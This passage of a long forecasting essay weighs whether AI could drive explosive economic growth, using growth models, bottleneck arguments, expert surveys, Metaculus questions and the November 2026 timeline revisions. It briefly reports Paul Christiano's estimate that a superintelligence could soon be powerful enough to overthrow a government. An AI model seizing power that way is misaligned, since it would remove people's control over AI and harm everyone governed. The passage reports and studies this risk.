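Extra research effort can bring high returns even while research productivity falls. Over about 40 years, chipmakers got some 20 doublings of transistor count from roughly four doublings of effort, so $r$ was about 5. For the American economy as a whole, Roodman reports Bloom and colleagues' estimate that each doubling of productivity took 3.1 doublings of effort, which makes $r$ about 0.3. At that rate, productivity growth of 1% a year requires research effort to grow by 3.1% a year, several times as fast as the American population.

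One value is above 1 and the other is below it. Above 1, a feedback loop that runs only through research accelerates. But doubling transistor count is a much narrower achievement than doubling what a whole economy can produce from the same inputs, so neither value can be applied directly to AI research.

Growth can still accelerate even if new ideas become harder to find. In Roodman's theoretical model, output funds more people, equipment and education as well as more research. If all of those inputs double and technology improves even slightly, output more than doubles, which funds further increases in these inputs. He calculates that growth in this model would still accelerate with returns to research as low as Bloom and colleagues found. That result requires population to keep rising with output, a link that falling fertility has broken.

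## Is the recent pace a temporary anomaly?

World output now doubles in decades instead of centuries, and AI time horizons double in a few months. Calling this pace a temporary anomaly could mean that it is unusual compared with the past, that it cannot continue far into the future, or that it will end soon. There is good evidence that the pace is unusual and that it can't last forever, but a forecaster can't tell from either fact whether it will end in the next decade.

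In 1996, transistor counts and clock speeds were both growing at rates that couldn't last forever, yet only clock speeds stalled within the next ten years. Unsustainable growth can also speed up before it ends, as the growth in airspeed records did in 1956.

### More economies than atoms

Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* (2021) calculates how soon steady economic growth would run into physical limits. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, assumes growth of 2% a year, about the recent rate in the richest countries. Output then doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it has grown by a factor of

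$$1.02^{8200} \approx 3 \times 10^{70}$$

If the world economy kept growing at 2% a year, in 8,200 years it would be about $3 \times 10^{70}$ times its current size. The Milky Way probably contains fewer than $10^{70}$ atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's world economy.

Some readers objected that people can value things more and more without using more material. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky replies with a deliberately absurd example, in which one second of life is so good that it is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. He then supposes that every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a full year of such seconds. That economy would be about $3 \times 10^{78}$ times as large as today's, and 2% annual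 growth would reach that size in 9,150 years. If the limit were 100 million times higher, growth would reach it less than a thousand years later. He accepts that this isn't a proof, but he sees no reason to expect a trend only a couple of hundred years old to last another 10,000.

Energy would limit growth sooner. On his blog Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy calculates that if energy use grew 2.3% a year, it would reach the Sun's entire output in about 1,350 years. *This can go on pt 1 the simmer scenario* accepts Karnofsky's calculation but explores slower growth, which could last much longer. At 0.2% a year, economic output would take about 81,000 years to grow by Karnofsky's factor of $3 \times 10^{70}$.

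Robin Hanson, who proposed the growth modes, had already made a similar calculation with faster growth. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes his calculation that output doubling every 15 years would grow by a factor of $10^{200}$ in 10,000 years. His essay "This is the Dream Time" (2009, reprinted in *Our Motives*) calls the present a "brief period of very rapid growth and discovery". He expects our distant descendants to resemble our distant ancestors, with slow change, scattered societies and incomes near subsistence, a comparison he repeated 15 years later in *Dreamtime Drift*. People are rich now because income has grown faster than population. Once growth slows, he argues, groups that have many children will outgrow the economy unless someone stops them. The prediction about incomes is more speculative than the arithmetic, because it assumes that some groups will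 keep having large families for a very long time.

Hanson believes that present growth is exceptional and must end, but that it may first become hundreds of times faster. On The Jim Rutt Show, he estimated that an economy run by emulations, computer copies of human brains, could double every month, since factories could make new workers as fast as the economy needed them. He didn't expect this within a couple of decades, according to Magnus Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*. The faster stage would be short, because by Karnofsky's calculation an economy that doubled every year would reach the limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within 20.

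### What distant limits mean for the next fifty years

On a logistic curve, a ceiling hardly affects the growth rate until output gets close to it. Fifty years of 2% growth multiply output by 2.7. If the ceiling were only 1,000 times present output, growth in the fiftieth year would be 1.995% instead of 2%. With a ceiling $10^{70}$ times present output, the difference would be too small to measure. War or a lack of new ideas could still end growth far below the physical limit, but the number of atoms in the galaxy is not evidence that this will happen.

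Karnofsky heard the same objection from readers who told him to call back in a few thousand years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he answers that a very long view makes people more open to strange futures. That is a good reason to take stagnation, explosion and collapse seriously, but it doesn't help predict when any of them would happen.

Suppose we know only that 2% growth has to end within 8,200 years. If every year is equally likely to be its last, the chance that it ends in the next fifty is 0.6%. Gott's rule, applied to a trend 200 years old, gives 20%. Nearly all of that 20% comes from the trend's short history rather than the physical limit.

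AI's inputs are much closer to their limits. At its recent pace, training compute would grow by Karnofsky's factor in about a century, and developers would run out of money long before they ran out of atoms. "This can't go on" is therefore a far stronger argument about training compute than about economic output, although when that growth must end still depends on budgets.

Explosive economic growth would also reach physical limits within a human lifetime. At 30% a year, output grows about 500,000-fold in fifty years. If energy use grew at the same rate, an economy confined to the Earth would need all the sunlight that reaches the planet, roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's light, after about 35 years.

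Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* also suggests that growth may slow, returning to the mean, because it was negligible for most of history. That is reasonable to expect when an unusual result comes from luck, as when a student guesses well on one exam. But world growth has been far above its pre-1500 average of about 0.04% a year in every period since 1820, so something lasting must have changed. Growth would return to the old average only if that change were undone.

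### The case for another acceleration

Since 1900, the world economy has grown about 3% a year, doubling every 20 to 30 years. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) asks whether it could grow by 30% a year this century, doubling every two to three years. As Davidson argues, machines that could replace workers would restore a feedback loop that ended when fertility fell, in which more output supported more people, who came up with more ideas for raising output.

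A simple model shows how productive these machines would have to be. Suppose machines do all the work and $K$ is the value of the stock of machines. Each dollar's worth produces $A$ dollars of output a year, society invests a share $s$ of output in new machines, and a fraction $\delta$ of the stock wears out each year. The stock then grows at the rate

$$\frac{1}{K}\frac{dK}{dt} = sA - \delta$$

If $A$ stays constant, output grows at the same rate as capital. For an economy like today's, illustrative values of $s = 25\%$, $A = 1/3$ and $\delta = 5\%$ give growth of 3.3%. Today, building more machines without adding workers would lower $A$, but it need not fall if machines can do the workers' jobs. For 30% growth at the same rate of investment, $A$ has to be 1.4, about four times as high. A machine worker that cost $50,000 to build and run would then have to produce $70,000 of output a year,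 or $35,000 if society invested half its output. Software may reach that level for office work well before robots reach it for construction or nursing. If the machines also improve technology, $A$ keeps rising and growth accelerates.

Newer models reach explosive growth in other ways. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a growing economy produces more data, which lets AI automate more tasks. Growth stays finite if only data or only capital accumulates, but when both do, each adds to the other and output becomes infinite in a finite time. Like earlier formulas that reach infinity, the model shows that growth could accelerate under its assumptions, but not when.

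Economic statistics might not reveal such an acceleration until late. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) points out that a smooth hyperbolic formula doesn't show how early an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. In the simplest hyperbola, growth that starts at 3% a year reaches 4.3% after 10 years, 7.5% after 20 and 30% after 30. The formula gives infinity about three years later. World growth already varies from slightly below zero to about 7%, according to Karnofsky, so the first decade of an explosion could look like a run of good years. Ordinary growth today is therefore weak evidence against an explosion in the 2050s, but better evidence against one that should already be well under way.

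Published scenarios for economic growth differ widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several with a historical trend of 2.07% a year. Growth is 2.19% in the scenario it derives from Daron Acemoglu's work and rises to 18% by 2045 in one from Korinek and Suh. Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests growth could reach 30% a year by the end of this decade.

### Bottlenecks

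The economist Charles Jones also considers faster growth possible, but he expects it to be delayed by "weak links", tasks that limit the value of all the others. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that our desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet we aren't 100 million times as productive. People still have to decide what to calculate. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

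A standard formula shows why it has to be the vast majority. Let $x$ be the amount of work done in tasks that AI can do and $z$ the amount done in all other tasks, with both starting at 1. If the AI tasks account for a share $s$ of the economy, output is

$$Y = \left(\frac{s}{x} + \frac{1-s}{z}\right)^{-1}$$

Now let AI make $x$ infinite while $z$ stays at 1. The first term disappears, and output rises only to $1/(1-s)$.

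| Share of the economy in which AI makes work unlimited | Rise in output | Extra growth per year, if spread over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02-fold | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2-fold | 3.5% |
| 90% | 10-fold | 12% |
| 99% | 100-fold | 26% |

Software is about 2% of American output, so by this formula unlimited software would make Americans only 2% richer. Twenty years of 30% growth would multiply output 190-fold, which requires AI to take over 99.5% of the economy. The calculation understates the gains because displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks and raise $z$. It also assumes a fixed value for how easily plentiful work can replace scarce work. Automating half the economy would more than double output if replacement were easier than the formula assumes, but wouldn't raise output if replacement were impossible.

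Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate from American data that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation therefore raises economic growth by moving tasks from workers to machines, which improve faster. Automation accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists.

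Their projections depend heavily on how fast automation proceeds. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites results from the paper in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion becomes detectable some time after 2100. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30% on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Weak links are a convincing reason to expect growth to lag behind AI's abilities, but a less convincing guide to how long the lag would last, because past automation used machines that could do only a few kinds of mental work.

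Physical work could be the hardest bottleneck to remove. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) defines a bottleneck as a task that keeps output from growing without limit unless the amount of the task done, or the value of doing a little more of it, also grows without limit. If even one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price, people will keep a role in the economy no matter how much computing power there is. The paper assumes that such bottlenecks exist. Even if they do, they matter much less for forecasts of analytical reasoning, because AI could outperform every mathematician while the speed of builders and nurses still limited economic growth.

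Bottlenecks within research are more relevant. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) suggests that progress might soon slow. It argues that slow innovation in one field holds back the fields that depend on it, that researchers may already have made the easy discoveries, and that models could deteriorate if they learn mostly from text written by other models. Measurements from 2026 showed no slowdown in time horizons, and the training data problem matters less in fields with checkable answers.

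A lull can also look like the end of a trend. Vinding, arguing against a growth explosion, wrote that the growth in compute for the largest training runs didn't seem to have continued after 2018 and had probably been unsustainable, citing DeepMind's losses, which rose from $154 million in 2016 to $572 million in 2018. But the fivefold yearly growth came afterwards. His argument also rested partly on many technologies being near their physical ceilings. Electric motors, for example, are already about 90% efficient, so they can't become ten times more efficient. That point still holds for motors but has little bearing on AI.

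### Slow adoption and "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change the economy over decades. They compare it to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject both hopeful and fearful views of AI as something like a separate species.

In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the development and adoption of AI into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users try simple applications, and people adapt how they live and work only later. Each stage takes time. A high test score doesn't show that a product will be useful, and OpenAI's records of real research tasks support him on that point.

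Slow adoption would delay AI's effect on the economy much more than its ability to reason. If AI surpassed people at every analytical task in 2028 but hospitals and courts took twenty years to reorganise around it, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy even if the most aggressive forecasters were right about AI's ability. Adoption affects that ability mainly when AI is used for AI research, and AI companies adopt AI fastest. Anthropic's staff, for example, were using internal models before the public could. So AI research could speed up even if most of the economy adopts AI slowly.

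Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they are expanding their essay into a book for 2027. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a forum reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is so, it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

Regulation could slow both development and adoption. Governments would have a strong reason to hold back if AI seemed dangerous, but they would also give up economic growth. If two economies started at the same size and one grew 30% a year while the other grew 3%, the first would be about ten times as large after ten years. That makes it hard to imagine every country refusing explosive growth for decades. A delay of a few years is easier to imagine, because only a few companies train the most capable models. Such a delay could make many of the forecasts for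 2027 wrong even if there were no technical obstacle.

### Do claims of an exceptional time deserve a low prior?

People in many periods have believed they were living at a turning point in history, and most of them were wrong. This suggests starting with a low prior, the probability assigned to a claim before looking at the particular evidence for it. If humanity lasts a million years, or 10,000 centuries, a century chosen at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having the fastest growth. On this argument, anyone who thinks AI will make ours the fastest needs extremely strong evidence.

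Even without assuming anything about AI, we already know that this century isn't typical. Karnofsky points out that the 20th and 21st centuries have had the fastest growth so far. Growth at today's rate can last at most another 82 centuries or so, which means this century will probably be among the 80 or so fastest ever, though it could rank lower if economies repeatedly shrank and regrew. The chance that it is the very fastest is then more like 1 in 80. To reach even odds, a forecaster needs evidence about 80 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, instead of 10,000 times.

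Karnofsky also uses Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery as a rough measure of scientific progress. The book begins in 4 million BC, yet 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500. Karnofsky admits that reference works favour the recent past, but the economic estimates show a similar concentration.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the idea of an exceptional century outright, but it is much less useful for forecasting a particular decade. Someone in 1970 could have made nearly the same argument from similar facts, and world growth slowed afterward.

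The low-prior argument is also weaker against forecasts of analytical reasoning than against claims about the most important century. If AI ever surpasses people at such reasoning, it must do so in some decade, which needn't be the most important in history. Davidson's estimate of about 0.3% a year, based on the years of failure, is a more relevant starting point than 1 in 10,000 centuries. Evidence such as the growth of time horizons should then change that estimate substantially.

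### Which stretch of data to extrapolate

Karnofsky draws two charts from the same estimates of world output. On a logarithmic scale, the one that starts in 1950 looks like a straight line, while the one that starts in 5000 BC curves sharply upwards. The right starting date for a forecast depends on which past causes will still be at work in the period being forecast.

A forecaster who expects ordinary growth to continue can use the data since 1950. One who expects machines to replace workers has reason to include the millennia when the population grew with output. Those who hold the weak-links view look to the history of automation, while Narayanan and Kapoor look to the decades it took for electricity and the internet to spread.

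The same choice arises with METR's time horizons, over a much shorter period. If the recent speed-up came from a one-off expansion of reinforcement learning, doubling times should drift back towards 196 days, the average since 2019, but if AI has permanently sped up research, there is more reason to use the 89 days measured since 2024. The next table again starts from 16 hours in April 2026. Its middle column uses the 89-day doubling time for one year and the 196-day doubling time after that.

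| 50% horizon | 89 days throughout | 89 days until April 2027, then 196 | 196 days throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | January 2027 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| One working year | December 2027 | October 2028 | December 2029 |
| 125 working years | August 2029 | July 2032 | September 2033 |

If the fast rate ends in April 2027, the one-month forecast doesn't change, but the forecast for 125 working years moves almost three years later. Someone who believes the pace is temporary therefore still has to estimate when it will end. Using a doubling time of 196 days throughout means assuming that the fast rate had already ended by April 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the doubling time of 3.6 months reported that November. If AI is still speeding up its own development, even the dates in the left-hand column are too late.

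## Expert forecasts and their track record

A forecaster who can't choose between curves can ask experts for a date instead. Experts' recent median forecasts range from 2028 to 2098, partly because different surveys covered different events. The dates in some older forecasts have now passed, so we can check how accurate expert judgement has been, at least over a few years.

### The AI Impacts surveys

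Katja Grace of AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. In 2016 and 2022 she invited people who had published at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 she expanded the pool to six conferences and journals and wrote to about 20,000 people, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited replied. The team analysed 1,580 of those replies after removing people it had invited by mistake.

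Some respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence would be possible, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others estimated when machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The instructions, which Zvi quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*, were to consider what would be feasible rather than what employers would adopt, and to assume that science continued without major disruption.

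| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median, every task | Median, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 dates and the first two response rates come from *Through a Glass Darkly*, by the writer Scott Alexander (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) first reported the 2023 survey, and its journal version gives the medians for 2022 and 2023. Portfolio gives the 2022 median as 2059 instead of 2060.

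Each date is the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance, and the spread around it is very wide. In 2023 the researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047.

A response rate of 10% to 15% would be a serious problem if people who expected AI soon were more likely to respond. Grace tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and paying people to take part. In 2023 her team also looked up many of the people who hadn't responded. People whose first degree was from Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond and expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, so a balanced sample would have given a slightly earlier date. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less. Grace calls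 the forecasts rough estimates.

The median forecast for when AI will be able to do every task has moved earlier with each survey, from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away in 2024. People who use all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should already have made it. Three moves in the same direction, one of them by a single year, are weak evidence that the researchers have been too slow to revise. They gave their 2024 answers before GPT-5 and the models that followed it, so it would not be surprising if their median today were earlier than 2042.

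### Every task or every occupation?

An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Consistent answers would therefore put the automation of all occupations no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers in the 2024 survey put full automation 56 years later.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves to produce this gap. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't have come from asking more optimistic people about tasks. It must come mostly from how the questions were worded and what came before them.

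Respondents reached the occupations question at the end of a list of particular jobs, according to Alexander. They may have been thinking of the hardest of those jobs, while "every task" is too abstract to suggest an example. A job also involves responsibility, licences and customers who might prefer a person, so some respondents may have estimated when employers would replace people, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. These explanations are guesses, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and wording may contribute.

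Alexander's explanation is that most of these researchers had no settled view to report. Someone who builds vision software or robot arms may never have thought about the automation of all work, and a small change in wording can greatly change an opinion formed on the spot. The survey's history supports him. Two measures of the same belief should at least move in the same direction, but between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date for all tasks moved one year earlier while the date for all occupations moved 26 years later.

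The choice of question also affects the forecast more than eight years of progress in AI have. The forecast dates are now 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. That gap of 56 years is larger than the change in either date since 2016, which was 19 years for tasks and 40 for occupations. Anyone who cites 2042 as the view of AI researchers should therefore cite 2098 too.

### Panels and forecasting websites

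*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys, which repeatedly question the same computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. In April and May 2026, the institute asked about an AGI that would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, while superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, expect it in 2047.

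The condition makes 2050 look earlier than it is. If there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and half of that falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$$

The year in which the overall chance reaches 50% is the year in which the conditional chance reaches $0.5/0.8 = 62.5\%$, which must be later than 2050. (This treats the panel's medians as if they were one person's forecast, which is only roughly right.)

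Metaculus has two long-running questions about when general AI will arrive. As of 26 July 2026, the median forecast for "weakly general AI" was 23 August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters, and the median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, from about 1,900. According to Alexander, both systems have to pass for human in conversation. The weaker one also has to pass the SAT, an American college admission test, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The stronger one also needs expert knowledge of every subject, enough programming skill to pass a job interview, and the ability to build a Lego model.

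The Metaculus dates have moved erratically. The median for the weaker question started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason, and fell again in April 2022, when Google published a paper about its PaLM model. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly affected it. Since 2022 the two medians have stayed in the late 2020s and early 2030s, while the surveyed researchers' date has moved 18 years earlier.

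| Forecast | Asked | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Machines can do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
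| Metaculus, weakly general AI | By July 2026 | AI passes a fixed set of fairly easy tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | By July 2026 | AI passes harder tests, including a physical one | October 2032 |

A system could pass every test on the Metaculus list and still be worse than people at thousands of jobs, so this table doesn't show that Metaculus users are 10 or 18 years more optimistic than everyone else. Alexander notes that in 2023 Metaculus users expected AI to beat people at everything one to five years after it met both sets of conditions. Adding that gap to October 2032 gives 2033 to 2037, which is a fairer range to compare with 2042.

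Different definitions don't fully explain why the forecasts differ, though. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers would presumably also meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which excludes physical jobs. Its experts, who were asked more than a year after the AI Impacts respondents, should therefore have given an earlier date, but they gave a later one. Either the two groups disagree about more than the meaning of AGI, or the wording of the questions had another large effect.

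Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an even shorter forecast, from a poll that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. Of 103 AI researchers, 22% thought that AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. The poll used a much weaker definition, the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, and its sample is too small and too loosely chosen to be strong evidence. But 52% of the group thought that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so some of them apparently expect one soon.

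None of these questions is about analytical reasoning alone. Every definition in the table except the weakest Metaculus one includes physical work or the whole range of professional jobs, so AI could surpass people at analytical reasoning years before any of these dates.

### Who changed their minds in November 2026

All of these medians predate METR's study of Anthropic. After it was published, several prominent forecasters moved their dates much earlier. Zvi reports that Eli Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, in line with the AI Futures Project's new forecast.

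Paul Christiano is a safety researcher who helped develop the training method behind modern chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He gives a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, companies could have a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Zvi, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026). In a public lecture the same month, he said he saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). One of his reasons was that AI had brought more advances in mathematics in October than in the previous decade, and he asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning.

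A 1 in 3 chance within a year doesn't mean that Christiano expects superintelligence within a year. If the chance stayed at one third every year, the median would be

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(2/3)} \approx 1.7\text{ years}$$

away, in the middle of 2028. This is a much more demanding event than surpassing people at analytical reasoning, for which his forecast is presumably earlier.

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2022 median forecast for transformative AI was around 2040, now says that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", as quoted in Mother Jones. She was describing what simple extrapolation gives, so her statement isn't a new median forecast of 2027.

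These revisions shouldn't count as independent opinions, because all the forecasters were responding to one report, and only METR and Anthropic have seen its most important evidence. Cotra works at METR, and she and Christiano are married. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes experts who had thought this kind of self-improvement was further off until the report changed their minds. Their reaction shows how persuasive they found the report but adds little to its evidence.

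Other forecasters changed their views less or not at all. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says he made only minor changes because the AI companies had already been describing the same acceleration. Naam still holds that records of real work contradict the fast forecasts. OpenAI also gave the sceptics some support in November. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, using an index similar to the one METR used at Anthropic.

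METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, according to Zvi, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. His forecast was far too low if AI has raised Anthropic's pace 1.7 times. But if METR's lower estimate, which includes models from other developers, is closer to the truth, AI's contribution is about 1.3 times, which is within his range.

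### How earlier forecasts turned out

People have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, studied 95 predictions that gave a date. More than a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts gave similar answers, and predictions that had already failed resembled those still open. We would expect this pattern if people chose a comfortable number of years ahead rather than working out a date. The collection may exaggerate the clustering, because someone who expects AI in 300 years has little reason to publish a prediction.

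The 2016 AI Impacts survey allows a better test, because Grace fixed a list of 32 narrower milestones in advance. When Alexander checked them in 2023, he counted six milestones for which the researchers' median forecast was too early and six for which it was too late. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did so that year. The only milestone outside their 90% range was beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, which AI had not done by the end of that range.

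The 2022 survey, which put the same questions to a similar sample, produced poor forecasts. Nine milestones were reached earlier than the median forecast, and none were reached later. The researchers surveyed had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so early. Their median forecast for poker was 2027, although an AI system had already mastered it in 2019. ChatGPT met five of the milestones three months after the survey closed, when the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

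Researchers are unlikely to have become so much worse at forecasting in six years. Alexander suspects that they gave similar waiting times in both surveys, a few years for what sounded easy and five to ten for what sounded harder, and that those times happened to be right in 2016. The predicted date for the median milestone moved by three years between the surveys, halfway between keeping the same date and repeating the same waiting time, which would have made it six years later. The order in which the 2022 group expected AI to reach the milestones also had almost no correlation with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

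The scoring is doubtful. Alexander calls it hard and subjective, and his tables for the 2016 and 2022 surveys are inconsistent on two milestones. The 2016 table lists AI as having learned to transcribe accented speech as well as a person in 2022 and to build a 3D model from a video in 2021, while the 2022 table lists neither as achieved. Both are among the six milestones that came early in the 2016 survey, so a stricter judge would count only four. A judge who accepted both throughout would raise the number of early milestones in the 2022 survey from nine to eleven. Either change would slightly alter the researchers' apparent errors, but the 2022 group was too cautious under any scoring.

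The two milestones closest to analytical reasoning were both in mathematics, and they had the largest revisions on the list.

| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 |
| Prove new theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 |

Alexander counted neither as achieved in 2023. If the results announced in 2026 stand, AI has since taken part in proofs far above the level of an ordinary journal article. A judge might still object that mathematicians helped. If AI meets the condition for theorems in 2026, that will be 11 years before the median forecast from 2022 and 40 years before the one from 2016.

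*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI about an 81% chance or more of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it about 30% or less. Spread evenly over 15 years, those are yearly chances of about 10% and 2%. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of these problems, so if its announced proof holds and counts as AI's work, it came sooner than even the optimists expected.

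### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did better over a single year. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to predict several results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the 421 responses. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, much sooner than the researchers in Grace's surveys expected it.

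| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain as a share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |

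The last column is calculated from Epoch's figures. It is a stricter test than comparing final scores, because a forecaster who predicted no change on SWE-bench Verified would have missed the final score by only 9 points, less than the typical respondent's error on Cybench. By this measure, the forecasts were very accurate on the two tests closest to analytical work in mathematics and research, and mixed on the others.

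The respondents' forecasts were less accurate outside the tests. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The starting figure they saw was out of date, which explains only part of the error. Many assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, and even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. The respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

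People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher test scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. We therefore can't use a good record over one year to decide whose long-range date to trust. Two forecasters can agree about next year's scores but give long-range dates decades apart because they disagree about how much those scores matter, as Epoch says Lifland and Ege Erdil do.

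### Grading AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the first year of their scenario with what happened. For each quantitative prediction, they calculated how fast the quantity had changed relative to the scenario. In February 2026 they concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75% using newer data. An event the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take 37 months at the lower pace and 32 at the higher.

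The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction is used. The 80% horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which contained an error. The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction and got 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they considered a worse indicator.

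The measure with the most influence on their later forecasts is how much AI helps AI research. In February they graded it as behind the scenario, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. In November they graded it as five months ahead. The scenario stayed the same, so the change mostly reflects either a real surge in those nine months or the difficulty of measuring how much AI helps.

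### Do trend forecasts beat judgement?

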